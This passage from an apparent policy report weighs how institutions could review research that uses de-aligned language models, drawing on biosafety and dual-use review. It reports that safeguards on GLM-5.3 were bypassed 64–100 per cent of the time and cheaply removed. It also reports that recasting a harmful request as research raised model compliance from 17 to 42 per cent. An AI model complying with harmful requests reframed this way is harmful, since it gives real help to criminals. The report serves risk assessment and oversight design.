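This score is rough, partly because each question has four options and a model guessing at random would get about a quarter of them right. This inflates the small models' scores most. After a standard correction for guessing, accuracy would rise from 40 per cent for the smallest model to 80 per cent for the largest. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score may also overstate the danger, because a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones.

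The strongest open models have since moved well beyond answering test questions. In September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders five months earlier, succeeded in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent, Mythos Preview scored 6 per cent, and GLM-5.3's predecessor scored zero.

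A misuser may also not need a de-aligned model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and Vonk puts the cost of removing them altogether at about $1,200. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had already found that the safeguards on the unaltered predecessor, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. Removing refusal from such a model adds little to its usefulness for hacking, although it might add more in biology, where the safeguards blocked some sensitive questions.

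In July 2026, counter-terrorism researchers published a pilot benchmark in which they graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models and compared them with what a competent person could find by searching the web. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a search would return. When the researchers changed only the stated purpose of a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent. Two de-aligned models in the sample were clearly more willing, complying with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, though two is a small sample. But someone prepared to lie can get a good deal of help from ordinary models, and a reviewer should count that help as already available.

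### Evidence of misuse

It is much harder to find out what people do with altered models, because users run them on their own machines. Most of the evidence is therefore about products that other people have built on the models.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 52 web services that ran on unguarded models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The paper also found 32 listings that involved such models among 16,106 collected from three underground forums. Some advertised services, while others taught readers to build their own.

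Estimates of malicious software built with altered models vary widely. On a public code-sharing site, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended altered models, and classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which drew on an earlier search of the same site, reported 229 applications and classed 14, or 6 per cent, as malicious, all of them for erotic role-play or storytelling. Part of the disagreement is over the remaining applications, which 10a Labs labels "ambiguous" but the earlier researchers thought had mostly benign purposes. Neither count shows that anyone has used these applications to hurt someone.

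Direct evidence was still anecdotal when NPR looked into it in May 2026. In one example, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. NPR also described legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release (reported in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is some evidence against predictions of immediate catastrophe. It is weaker evidence against slower or smaller harms, because investigators may take longer than a month to attribute an attack and may never learn which model the attacker used.

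### The argument that one more model adds almost nothing

Suppose a university group downloads a public de-aligned model of 8 billion parameters, and a criminal steals the group's copy. The criminal could have downloaded the same file in minutes, so the theft adds nothing to what the criminal could do, however harmful the model is.

The argument is nearly as strong if the group de-aligns a popular small model itself, since other people have probably altered the same one. Sokhansanj found that the most common size among altered models was about 8 billion parameters, with around 1,750 examples, and 41 per cent of the entries in 10a Labs' count had between 3 and 8 billion. Arditi and colleagues made a similar argument about publishing their method.

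There is also some evidence that a shortage of models was not what held developers back. According to 10a Labs, they were creating about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, when altered models became easier to install, several months before the number of new ones jumped. If ease of use was the constraint, one more model would have made little difference, though a project that packaged a model for easy use might have made more.

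One objection is that each of the thousand or so producers could say that their own model made little difference, yet together they created a supply that no single takedown can remove. This is a good objection to uploading another model, because each public copy makes the supply a little harder to withdraw. It is much weaker against a private copy that a team uses and then deletes, because that copy adds to the supply only if it leaks.

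A more serious difficulty is that the argument depends on how good the existing models are. Even if there are thousands of them, a criminal who wants reliable instructions for a particular crime may find them all too weak to be useful. A reviewer should therefore ask the applicant to name the closest public equivalent, rather than just cite the number of public models, and to explain why it is as capable, as likely to comply and as easy to use on the subject in question.

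### A formula for marginal risk

A simple formula can help a reviewer see where a project's risk comes from:

marginal risk = chance of leakage × share without an equivalent × help given × harm

- The chance of leakage is the probability that someone gets the material who should not have it, through theft, carelessness or a dishonest insider.
- The share without an equivalent is the fraction of likely misusers who could not get something as good elsewhere.
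- The help given is the amount by which the material raises such a person's chance of success.
- The harm is the total damage if every likely misuser succeeded.

A hypothetical research project on fraud holds an ordinary de-aligned model with 8 billion parameters and a dataset of 2,000 fraud scripts, from which specialists have removed the unconvincing ones. If a leak would reach 100 fraudsters and each could steal $50,000, the harm term is $5 million. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured.

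| | Leaked model | Leaked, curated dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leakage | 2% | 5% |
| Share without an equivalent | 1% | 60% |
| Help given (rise in chance of success) | 5 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Harm if all succeeded | $5 million | $5 million |
| Marginal risk | $50 | $15,000 |

For the model, the calculation is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 × $5,000,000 = $50. For the dataset, it is 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.10 × $5,000,000 = $15,000. The dataset is more likely to leak because it is a small text file that passes between annotators and collaborators, whereas a model of this size is typically about 16 gigabytes. The dataset also helps a fraudster more, because someone has already picked out the good scripts. But most of the 300-fold difference comes from the share without an equivalent, which is 60 times higher for the dataset.

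Anyone with a de-aligned model could generate the same raw scripts, but in this example the specialists' sorting creates nearly all the added risk. Without it, the dataset's second and third terms would be the same as the model's, and its marginal risk would fall to $125. A team that guards its model carefully but emails its cleaned dataset to collaborators is protecting the one that adds less risk.

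If a group releases its model on purpose, the chance of leakage in the formula becomes 100 per cent, and the model's marginal risk rises from $50 to $2,500. That is still modest, because almost everyone already has an equivalent.

A reviewer should not rely heavily on the dollar totals. If each of the four estimates could be off by a factor of three, their product could be off by a factor of 81 in either direction. The terms also affect one another. A person who cannot find a public de-aligned model may not know how to run a stolen one either, so the third term should measure how much the model would help that person, not a typical criminal. For a weapon that could kill thousands, the harm term is so large that small errors in the other three can change the decision.

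The formula is more useful for comparing two versions of a project. Halving the number of people with access might halve the first term. Keeping only the answers the classifier needs might lower the third. If the applicant and the reviewer disagree, they can at least find out which term they disagree about.

### Where the argument fails

When de-aligned models are already common, the argument that a project adds little risk depends on outsiders having access to equivalents of almost everything the project creates or holds. The argument fails if the project creates or holds something they cannot easily replace.

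A de-aligned model most clearly adds risk when its base model is stronger than those already in circulation. Most publicly available de-aligned models are small, and results from Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability much more in large models than in small ones. If a team de-aligns a powerful open model soon after its release, the team's copy may be among the first. A criminal group with money and skill could make its own, given the price that Vonk reports for GLM-5.3, but a less skilled person would have to wait until someone posted one. Very large models also need expensive hardware, which limits the number of people who could use a stolen copy.

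A developer's helpful-only model has no public equivalent at first, but open models catch up over time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that recent open models had the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. On this estimate, a leak of the helpful-only version of a newly released model might give hackers its cyber skills roughly half a year before open models would. The gap was somewhat longer for extended attacks, and it may differ in other fields. A reviewer should date any estimate of marginal risk and expect to revise it within months.

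A specialised dataset can be hard to replace even when the model that generated it is easy to replace. 10a Labs found only 178 harmful datasets, about one for every 20 original altered models. Harmful datasets may be less scarce than this suggests, since *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 398 with harmful content and another 161 with refusals removed. But a general collection of harmful answers can't replace a detailed one on a single dangerous subject.

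Datasets can also spread through the models that people train on them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* linked 454 models to training on harmful datasets. At least 11 of those datasets contained text written by unguarded models, which is the kind of text a classifier project produces. Deleting a leaked dataset will not remove the models that people have already trained on it and shared.

Verified content is more dangerous than unverified content on the same subject. A de-aligned model mixes useful answers with vague or mistaken ones, and a novice often cannot tell them apart. If an expert has marked which instructions would work, the novice no longer needs the expertise to judge them. Dombrowski and colleagues took this kind of danger into account when they released 1,111 questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks but withheld the answers.

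A classifier needs answers labeled as harmful, but it may not need an expert to confirm that those answers are technically correct. For the most dangerous subjects, a reviewer should ask why the team plans to check technical accuracy. Realistic answers with mistakes in the critical steps might train the classifier just as well, and the team could test this on a less dangerous subject first.

A new method for removing safeguards has a wider effect than any single altered model, because people can apply it to many models, including future ones. It adds the most risk where existing methods work badly. Sokhansanj found that Microsoft's Phi models made up 3.5 per cent of the altered models before March 2025 and 1.4 per cent afterwards, and suggested that their safeguards might be harder to remove. If so, a method that worked on them would give people seeking to misuse models something they could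 not already download.

Automating an old technique can add as much risk as inventing a new one, because a tool that turns a specialist's job into a single command reduces the skill a misuser needs. A classifier project seldom requires a new technique or tool, since researchers can usually download an altered model or use a published method. If an applicant proposes to develop a new technique or tool anyway, the reviewer should assess that work as a separate project with its own marginal risk.

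## What biosafety review does and how much of it carries over

The applicant usually makes the first estimate of a project's marginal risk and wants the project to go ahead, so someone else should check the estimate. Biologists have far more experience with such checks than AI researchers do. In the United States, local committees have reviewed experiments with altered genes since the 1970s, mainly to prevent accidents. Dual-use review, a newer and more troubled system, assesses whether someone could deliberately misuse the results. Misuse is a much greater risk than accidents for a project with a de-aligned model, so dual-use review is the more relevant precedent.

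### What a local committee does

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, sets the rules for local committees. Its Guidelines cover work with recombined or synthesised DNA or RNA. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an institution that takes NIH money for such work must apply the Guidelines to all such projects, including those NIH does not fund. It must also register an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews these experiments.

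The committee needs at least five members who together can judge the techniques and the risks to health and the environment. At least two must have no other tie to the institution, so that they can represent the people who live nearby. Members may not review a project they work on or have a financial interest in.

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, is the first to judge which rules apply. For most experiments that need approval, the investigator submits a document stating the source of the genetic material, the type of sequence, the organism that will receive it, whether that organism will make a new protein, and the planned containment measures. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells investigators who are unsure of the category to register the work anyway.

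The edition of the Guidelines now in force, from NIH (2024), grades experiments by the permission they need:

- A few, such as cloning the genes for extremely potent toxins, need approval from both NIH and the committee.
- Most work with disease-causing organisms needs the committee's approval before it starts.
- Some lower-risk work can start as soon as the investigator notifies the committee.
- The rest is exempt.

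The committee also decides how strictly the laboratory must contain the organism. It begins with the organism's risk group, a number from 1 to 4 that reflects how badly it can harm a healthy adult and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. It then sets a biosafety level, which describes the laboratory and how people work in it. The two numbers often match, but a genetic change can make an organism more dangerous or less, and the committee adjusts the level accordingly.

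| Biosafety level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Open bench, handwashing, basic training |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and ventilated cabinets for work that creates splashes or droplets |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards, all open handling inside cabinets |
| 4 | Ebola virus | An isolated zone, with air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets and a shower on the way out |

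Institutions still have duties after a project is approved. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* gives them 30 days to report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses. They must immediately report any spill or accident that clearly exposes someone at containment level 2, and even a possible exposure at levels 3 and 4. A committee cannot lower a project's containment level without NIH's agreement. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, records that since June 2025 institutions have had to post their committees' minutes online and NIH has published the members' names.

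NIH wants to replace this system and published a draft policy in August 2026 that would cover all hazardous biological material in laboratories, including unaltered natural pathogens. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents the change as wider oversight with less red tape for low-risk work. At present the full committee must consider every project that needs its approval. According to a table of proposed changes from NIH (2026), one member or a small group could approve some low-risk classes of work on the committee's behalf. Institutions would no longer report minor accidents to NIH, but they would have to publish all incident reports, including those on minor incidents.

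### From accidents to misuse

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but the result suggested that someone might alter smallpox in the same way. A committee that looked only for risks to laboratory staff would have had little reason to object to the experiment.

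*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (US National Research Council, 2004), usually called the Fink report after its chair, addressed legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Officials now call this dual-use research of concern. The report named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, and suggested that existing biosafety committees do most of the reviewing. It also led to the creation of a national advisory board on biosecurity.

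In July 2026 the White House listed seven outcomes that federal money may no longer support (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Most of them match something on the Fink panel's earlier list of seven experiments.

| Fink report, 2004 | US policy, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness |
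| Creating resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs | Creating resistance to useful prevention or treatment |
| Making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless organism virulent | Enhancing an agent's harmful consequences |
| Making a pathogen spread more easily | Increasing stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate |
| Changing which species it infects | Changing which species or tissues it infects |
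| Helping it evade detection | Helping it evade detection (listed together with resistance) |
| Turning an agent into a weapon | Partly covered by stability and ability to disseminate |
| No equivalent | Making people, animals or plants more susceptible |
| No equivalent | Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent |

The system around this list has been much less stable, going back to a dispute over bird flu. The H5N1 virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. In 2011, two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered viruses carrying the H5 protein so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

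In December 2011 the national advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year. Supporters of full publication argued that public-health laboratories needed to know which mutations to watch for. Critics replied that the papers would help a bioterrorist and encourage other laboratories to make similar viruses, any of which might escape. Withholding the details was also hard in practice, because nobody had set up a way to send them only to scientists with a good reason to see them. In March 2012 the board considered revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, and both appeared in full.

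The board got involved too late, whichever side was right about publication. The viruses already existed, so its members could argue only about how much to publish.

The government responded that month with a policy requiring agencies to check their projects for seven kinds of effect, but only in work with 15 listed agents. It gave institutions their own duties in 2014 and added a separate review for potential pandemic pathogens in 2017. A 2024 policy combined all three, with a much longer list of agents, and was to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months. NIH's *Implementation Update* records that on 7 May the agency withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy and stopped taking applications for "dangerous gain-of-function" research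 (gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger property).

### The rules in December 2026

The July 2026 policy replaces the 2024 policy and its predecessors from 2012, 2014 and 2017. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. An experiment that merely could produce such an outcome counts as "potential" dangerous research, and an agency may fund it after a review:

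1. The investigator states in writing whether the project meets either definition.
2. If it might, the investigator and a local review entity of at least five life scientists write an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering funding the project, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan may cover cybersecurity, access to materials and early disclosure to journals.
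4. A single national body advises the agency, normally within 90 days.
5. Once the work begins, the local entity checks it at least once a year. If it turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the team must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours.

An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of investigators' statements that their projects are not dangerous.

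Much of this system was still not in place in late 2026. The policy's deadlines were 18 October for the national body and 17 November for guidance from the agencies, though another passage gives the agencies 180 days instead of 120, which would move their deadline to January. Local entities have until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept previously flagged projects on hold until its own requirements were ready, and Harvard Medical School still listed them as paused in late November. The same list showed the draft biosafety policy as under consideration, so the 2024 Guidelines still govern the local committees.

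### How well the reviews have worked

The number of accidents that biosafety committees prevent is hard to estimate, because nearly every US institution that does this research has a committee, which leaves no obvious comparison group. In *The Lancet Microbe* in 2023, Blacksell and colleagues counted 309 laboratory-acquired infections reported worldwide between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes of pathogens. These counts are small for two decades of work, but they include only published cases, and nobody can turn them into a rate without knowing how much work the laboratories did.

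Two incidents in 2014 suggest that good rules and expensive buildings are not enough. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent anthrax samples to colleagues in lower-security laboratories, mistakenly believing they had killed the bacteria. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, though none fell ill. Weeks later, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus. The CDC scientists had relied on a procedure that did not work, and the NIH had lost track of what it held. The containment equipment did not fail in either case.

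Institutions have also failed to report accidents. In 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the laboratory, and the university broke federal law by not telling the CDC. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, found out the following year by requesting public records. The CDC suspended the university's work with the most dangerous agents, and the university later paid $1 million. This is a good argument for publishing minutes and incident reports, because an outside group found an infection that the university had not reported.

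A different weakness of dual-use review is that somebody has to recognise a project as dangerous and refer it. Under the 2017 review, US funding agencies had to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use enhanced pandemic pathogens. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found in 2023 that the health department had not explained what standard that phrase set. An agency could therefore refer almost nothing while following the policy in good faith.

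Lists of agents are easy to apply, but they leave out new organisms and surprising uses of old ones, as the mousepox case showed. Officials have tried to solve this by replacing the lists with broader definitions. The 2026 policy covers any biological agent. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy considers the possible consequences of the research. ASPR, which publishes the policy, promises "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

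Many scientists disagree about how clear the policy is. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing supporter of stricter oversight, thinks it could turn out too lax or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage infectious-disease research generally. The definitions give reviewers some help by excluding, for instance, outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. But "significant negative societal consequences" could still cover a great deal.

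This uncertainty has already delayed research. The same 虎嗅网 article reports that agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. If a project stopped in mid-2025 and was still waiting in late November 2026, it had lost well over a year, and a pause that long can end a project because its staff find other jobs. The American Society for Microbiology's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work.

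### What carries over to de-aligned models

A de-aligned model can distress the people who read its output, and an institution should look after them much as a laboratory looks after its staff. Otherwise, unlike a pathogen, which can infect bystanders, the model does harm only when somebody decides to misuse it. A classifier project therefore needs something closer to dual-use review, which is the part of the biological system with the weaker record, but several features of the local committees would still help.

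**Reviewers have more options before the work starts.** If a team has already generated 2,000 fraud scripts and paid specialists to pick out the convincing ones, a reviewer, like the advisory board in 2011, can discuss only storage and publication. A month earlier, the reviewer could have asked for a pilot without the de-aligned model or approved 500 scripts instead of 2,000.

The start of an AI project is harder to identify than the start of a biology project. A biologist needs laboratory space and organisms, and usually has to ask the institution for both. A student can download a de-aligned model to a laptop in an afternoon without anyone noticing. The institution therefore has to specify when a researcher must ask, and the obvious choice is before anyone on the team makes or downloads the model. The University of Oregon's advice to register doubtful cases also works here if registering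 takes only minutes.

**Graded scrutiny.** Most classifier projects will use small models that are already public, on subjects such as fraud or insults. Sending all of them to a full committee would repeat a practice that NIH now wants to drop. One trained reviewer could approve routine projects and pass unusual ones to the full group. How to assign hazard tiers to AI projects is a separate question, but it would be useful to follow biology in rating the hazard and the containment separately. A single combined score might hide the fact that a team has proposed weak security for dangerous material.

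The grades will be less reliable than in biology. Risk groups are based on decades of experience with real infections, including how many people died and which treatments worked. Nobody has a comparable record for harmful text. A committee that puts fraud scripts in a low tier is making an informed guess, and should be ready to change the tier when better open models appear.

**Local knowledge.** A national body can compare projects across the country, but people on site can more easily find out who shares a password or which research group keeps its data on a forgotten server. The two outside members would help too, since a panel of only machine-learning researchers may share the applicant's view of what is normal. The committee would also need someone who knows the harmful subject, because a language-model expert may not be able to tell whether a fraud script would work.

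In the US system, the local entity and the investigator write the assessment of risks and benefits together. That is tolerable when a separate national body will read the result. AI research has no such body, so a local committee that helped write the application would be approving its own work. An AI committee can advise applicants, but different people should make the decision.

The audit of negative statements, which checks projects that claim to need no review, may be the most useful idea in the 2026 policy, and it would take little effort to copy. An institution could ask every team that works with language models, including those that need no ethics-board approval, one question about de-aligned models and harmful completions, then check a sample of the teams that answered "no". If the sample turned up several mistakes, the institution would know that its instructions were unclear or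 that people were avoiding review.

**Incident reporting.** Biosafety's reporting deadlines carry over fairly easily. An institution might ask for a report within a day if someone outside the team has obtained the data, and within a month for a lesser breach of the rules. But laboratory accidents are often noticeable, because a glove tears or a worker gets ill, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place and may go unnoticed. A rule requiring people to report leaks will achieve little unless the project also keeps records that would reveal them.

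### What carries over badly

Physical containment is the biggest difference. A biosafety level consists largely of doors, airflow and protective clothing, which work because the organism has to travel through the room to get out. Model weights can leave through any network connection or on a memory stick, and the copy is as good as the original. An AI team can delete its own files, but it cannot confirm that no other copy exists, whereas a laboratory can confirm that heat has killed a virus. A locked room may be sensible for an AI project, but copying the four biosafety levels unchanged would lead a committee to overestimate what it had contained.

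An escaped virus, however, can spread from person to person without anyone intending it, whereas a leaked model spreads only when people choose to copy it, and they have little reason to copy an ordinary one. A single accident in most classifier projects is therefore far less serious than the worst accident in a level 4 laboratory.

Public access to the starting material also changes what a committee can achieve. Federal rules restrict who may hold the most dangerous pathogens, so a committee can keep a laboratory from working with them by refusing permission. Refusing to let one university team alter an open model does not keep such models from anyone else. The committee should therefore focus on what the project would add that outsiders could not easily get elsewhere.

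Control through funding is weak for the same reason. It works in biology because serious pathogen research needs expensive buildings and years of salaries, often paid for by the government. Even there, it doesn't reach everyone. The US policy states in its first footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function work would need a new law, and it can only encourage institutions without federal money to follow its procedures. The new rules on suppliers of synthetic DNA also bind only federally funded buyers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls on Congress to extend them to everyone.

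With de-aligned models the gap is much wider. Removing a model's refusals can cost very little, and most people who post altered models have probably never applied for a research grant, so a funding condition will not affect them. A funding condition could still work inside a university if, like NIH's, it bound the whole institution instead of the individual grant, so that a student with no funding would also have to ask permission.

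A fixed list of forbidden models would work even worse, because new altered models appear so quickly that the list would be out of date before the committee's next meeting. Listing base models instead would help only until the next release. The Fink panel's approach is more promising. The panel described what an experiment might achieve without naming the organism, and most of its descriptions are still in use after 22 years. An AI committee could do the same by asking, for example, whether the output would give a novice a complete and checked procedure for a serious crime. Such questions take more judgement than a list, and applicants will sometimes disagree about the answer. Publishing anonymised examples of past decisions would make the answers easier to predict. Critics of the 2026 policy say biologists now lack that predictability.

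### Proposals to review AI research in this way

Some AI developers and researchers have already borrowed from biosafety. In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, which were loosely modelled on biosafety levels and required stricter security and safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote the levels itself and decided which one applied to each model. The scheme did not include the independent review that biology gets from biosafety committees, which have outside members and answer to a funder.

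Grinbaum and Adomaitis's *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2024) proposes adapting the criteria for dual-use research of concern to language models. A common objection to such proposals has much less force against a rule for de-aligned models, because a team knows whether it has removed a model's refusals or collected thousands of harmful completions. The objection is that language models are useful for almost everything, so nearly any improvement could help a criminal a little. It is hard to answer when a rule covers all AI research.

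*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a Stanford University panel that examined 41 proposals for their risks to society before the university released grant money. More than half of the researchers surveyed said the process had influenced their project's design, and all said they were willing to go through it again. Their answers may be generous because their funding depended on the review, but they are some evidence against the fear that AI researchers would find any such review intolerable.

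In 2026 the US government mostly declined to extend biological review to AI. The July policy's funding ban excludes purely computational research, including model development, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". The ban does apply if a team proposes to make a dangerous organism that a computer helped to design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead set up a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. A university that trains a classifier on text about pathogens therefore cannot assume that the biological rules will bring its project to anyone's attention.

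Delay is perhaps the best argument against adopting the whole system. People who misuse models need nobody's approval, and the people who build classifiers are trying to keep up with them. Open models take an estimated four to seven months to match closed ones in cyber skills, and a 90-day review, the target for the US national body, would use up between two fifths and three quarters of that time. The wait may be worth it for a project on an unusually dangerous subject, but for a fraud classifier that uses a small public model, three months of review would probably do more harm than the project could. A committee that cannot answer such an applicant within a week or two should let a single member decide.

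## Choosing who reviews a project and how strictly

Few universities have a committee that reviews dangerous AI research the way biosafety committees review dangerous biology. A researcher who wants to use a de-aligned model might take the proposal to the university's human-subjects board, its biosafety committee, the funder, a model developer or a government AI institute. These bodies differ in what they are allowed to consider, what their members know, how independent they are and whether they can stop a project.

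### Why human-subjects boards usually decline

Most researchers would try the human-subjects board first, because it is the one they know. In the United States, its powers come from a federal regulation called the Common Rule. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US health department, defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher does at least one of the following:

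- obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, and uses or studies it
- obtains, uses, studies or generates private information that could identify the person

A fraud script made up by a model contains no information about a living person, so a team can generate thousands of them without having any human subjects. Even if the project did have human subjects, an institutional review board is not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. Those effects would probably include a criminal's use of a published dataset.

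Researchers disagree about whether studies that have people label text need ethics approval. *ReasoningShield* (2025), which describes a safety classifier, marks ethics approval as not applicable because its experts only labelled text, but *DANGERLENS* obtained ethics approval and informed consent for its two annotators.

Both positions are defensible, because a person who labels a text gives information about the text, not about themselves. Either way, the institution has the same duty to look after annotators. A classifier project does fall under the board's authority if the team tests its scam emails on volunteers, studies how annotators cope, or has the model imitate real people's private messages.

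Review boards can decline to review research even when it plainly affects people. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) recounts how one team tested whether it could slip security flaws into Linux, a widely used operating system, without telling the developers who maintain it. Peer reviewers advised the team to contact its board, which ruled that the study involved no human subjects. A leading security conference accepted the paper, but the team withdrew it after widespread criticism. A board that applies the same reasoning is unlikely to find human subjects in a study of model-written text.

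SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that boards try to reduce risks to bystanders, such as a participant's family, when those risks exceed the ordinary ones of daily life. But this advice applies to studies that already have human subjects. The committee acknowledged that research on unidentifiable data can also harm groups of people, and left that problem to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors.

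SACHRP also noted the common worry about "mission creep" and said boards could rely on other expert bodies where these exist. This suggests a modest but useful role for a human-subjects board. When its staff tell an applicant that a study has no human subjects, they can ask whether it involves de-aligned models and, if so, refer it to such a body. They will miss some projects, since many computing researchers never contact the board.

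### What the Menlo Report adds

Computer-security researchers faced this problem well before language models became common. *The Menlo Report* (2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts the principles of medical research ethics to computing. It takes three principles from the 1979 Belmont Report, the basis for the Common Rule, and adds a fourth.

| Principle | What it requires | In a classifier project |
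|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Get consent, and consider people whom the research affects without studying them | Tell annotators what they will read and let them stop |
| Beneficence | Weigh harms and benefits for everyone affected, and reduce the harms | Compare the classifier's likely value with the damage a leak could do |
| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly | Avoid giving all the worst material to the lowest-paid staff |
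| Respect for law and public interest (new) | Check the law, be open about methods and accept responsibility | Record who approved the project and why |

More importantly, *The Menlo Report* changes the question that triggers a review from whether the research involves human subjects to whether it has "human-harming potential". A collection of convincing fraud scripts clearly has that potential.

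The document also says that researchers must consider how criminals behave. A team should ask how criminals might use its published results, and whether that harm could outweigh the benefits. Criminals may exploit a newly published flaw before anyone can fix it, so timing matters too. A fraudster could likewise use scripts the day they leak, while a classifier trained on them might take months to reach users.

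These are good questions, but *The Menlo Report* deliberately recommends no way of enforcing them, and Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that Homeland Security has since archived it without a replacement. They also reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. When the papers discussed ethics, they mostly covered board approval, protecting participants and disclosing flaws responsibly, and seldom weighed harms against benefits. A project with a de-aligned model needs that weighing above all, so a reviewer should ask for it explicitly.

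### What Stanford's review changed

A funder can withhold money to make applicants answer questions about risk, as happens under Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review. Applicants for grants from a large AI institute at the university write a page or more on the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. At least two academics from different fields comment, and the review panel may ask the applicants to reply. The panel then makes a recommendation, but the funder has the final say.

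In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) measured the first-year effects. The panel asked for a reply on all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposals on which the panel asked for a reply | 16 of 41 |
| Small proposals on which the panel raised a new risk | 26 of 35 |
| Survey respondents who said the review influenced their design | 58% |
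| Interviewed researchers who could name a concrete change | 4 of 16 |

The last figure is the best evidence of actual change. One of those four researchers reorganised a whole project around privacy. Six others expected to make changes later, so the eventual share may have been higher. One researcher said the review could have made a difference if the team had not already collected its data. These figures do not show that the review prevented harm, and there was no comparison group. Some researchers had applied because they liked the idea of the review, which probably made the responses more favourable.

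One of the cases involved an argument similar to the one about common de-aligned models. A team building AI models to analyse satellite images admitted that authoritarian governments might use them for surveillance, but argued that such governments could already collect the data they needed. The panel pointed out that this assumed other datasets would be more attractive to a malicious user, but it did not require the team to answer this good criticism. A reviewer who hears the same argument about a de-aligned model should ask the team to compare the model's appeal to malicious users with that of the alternatives before approving the project.

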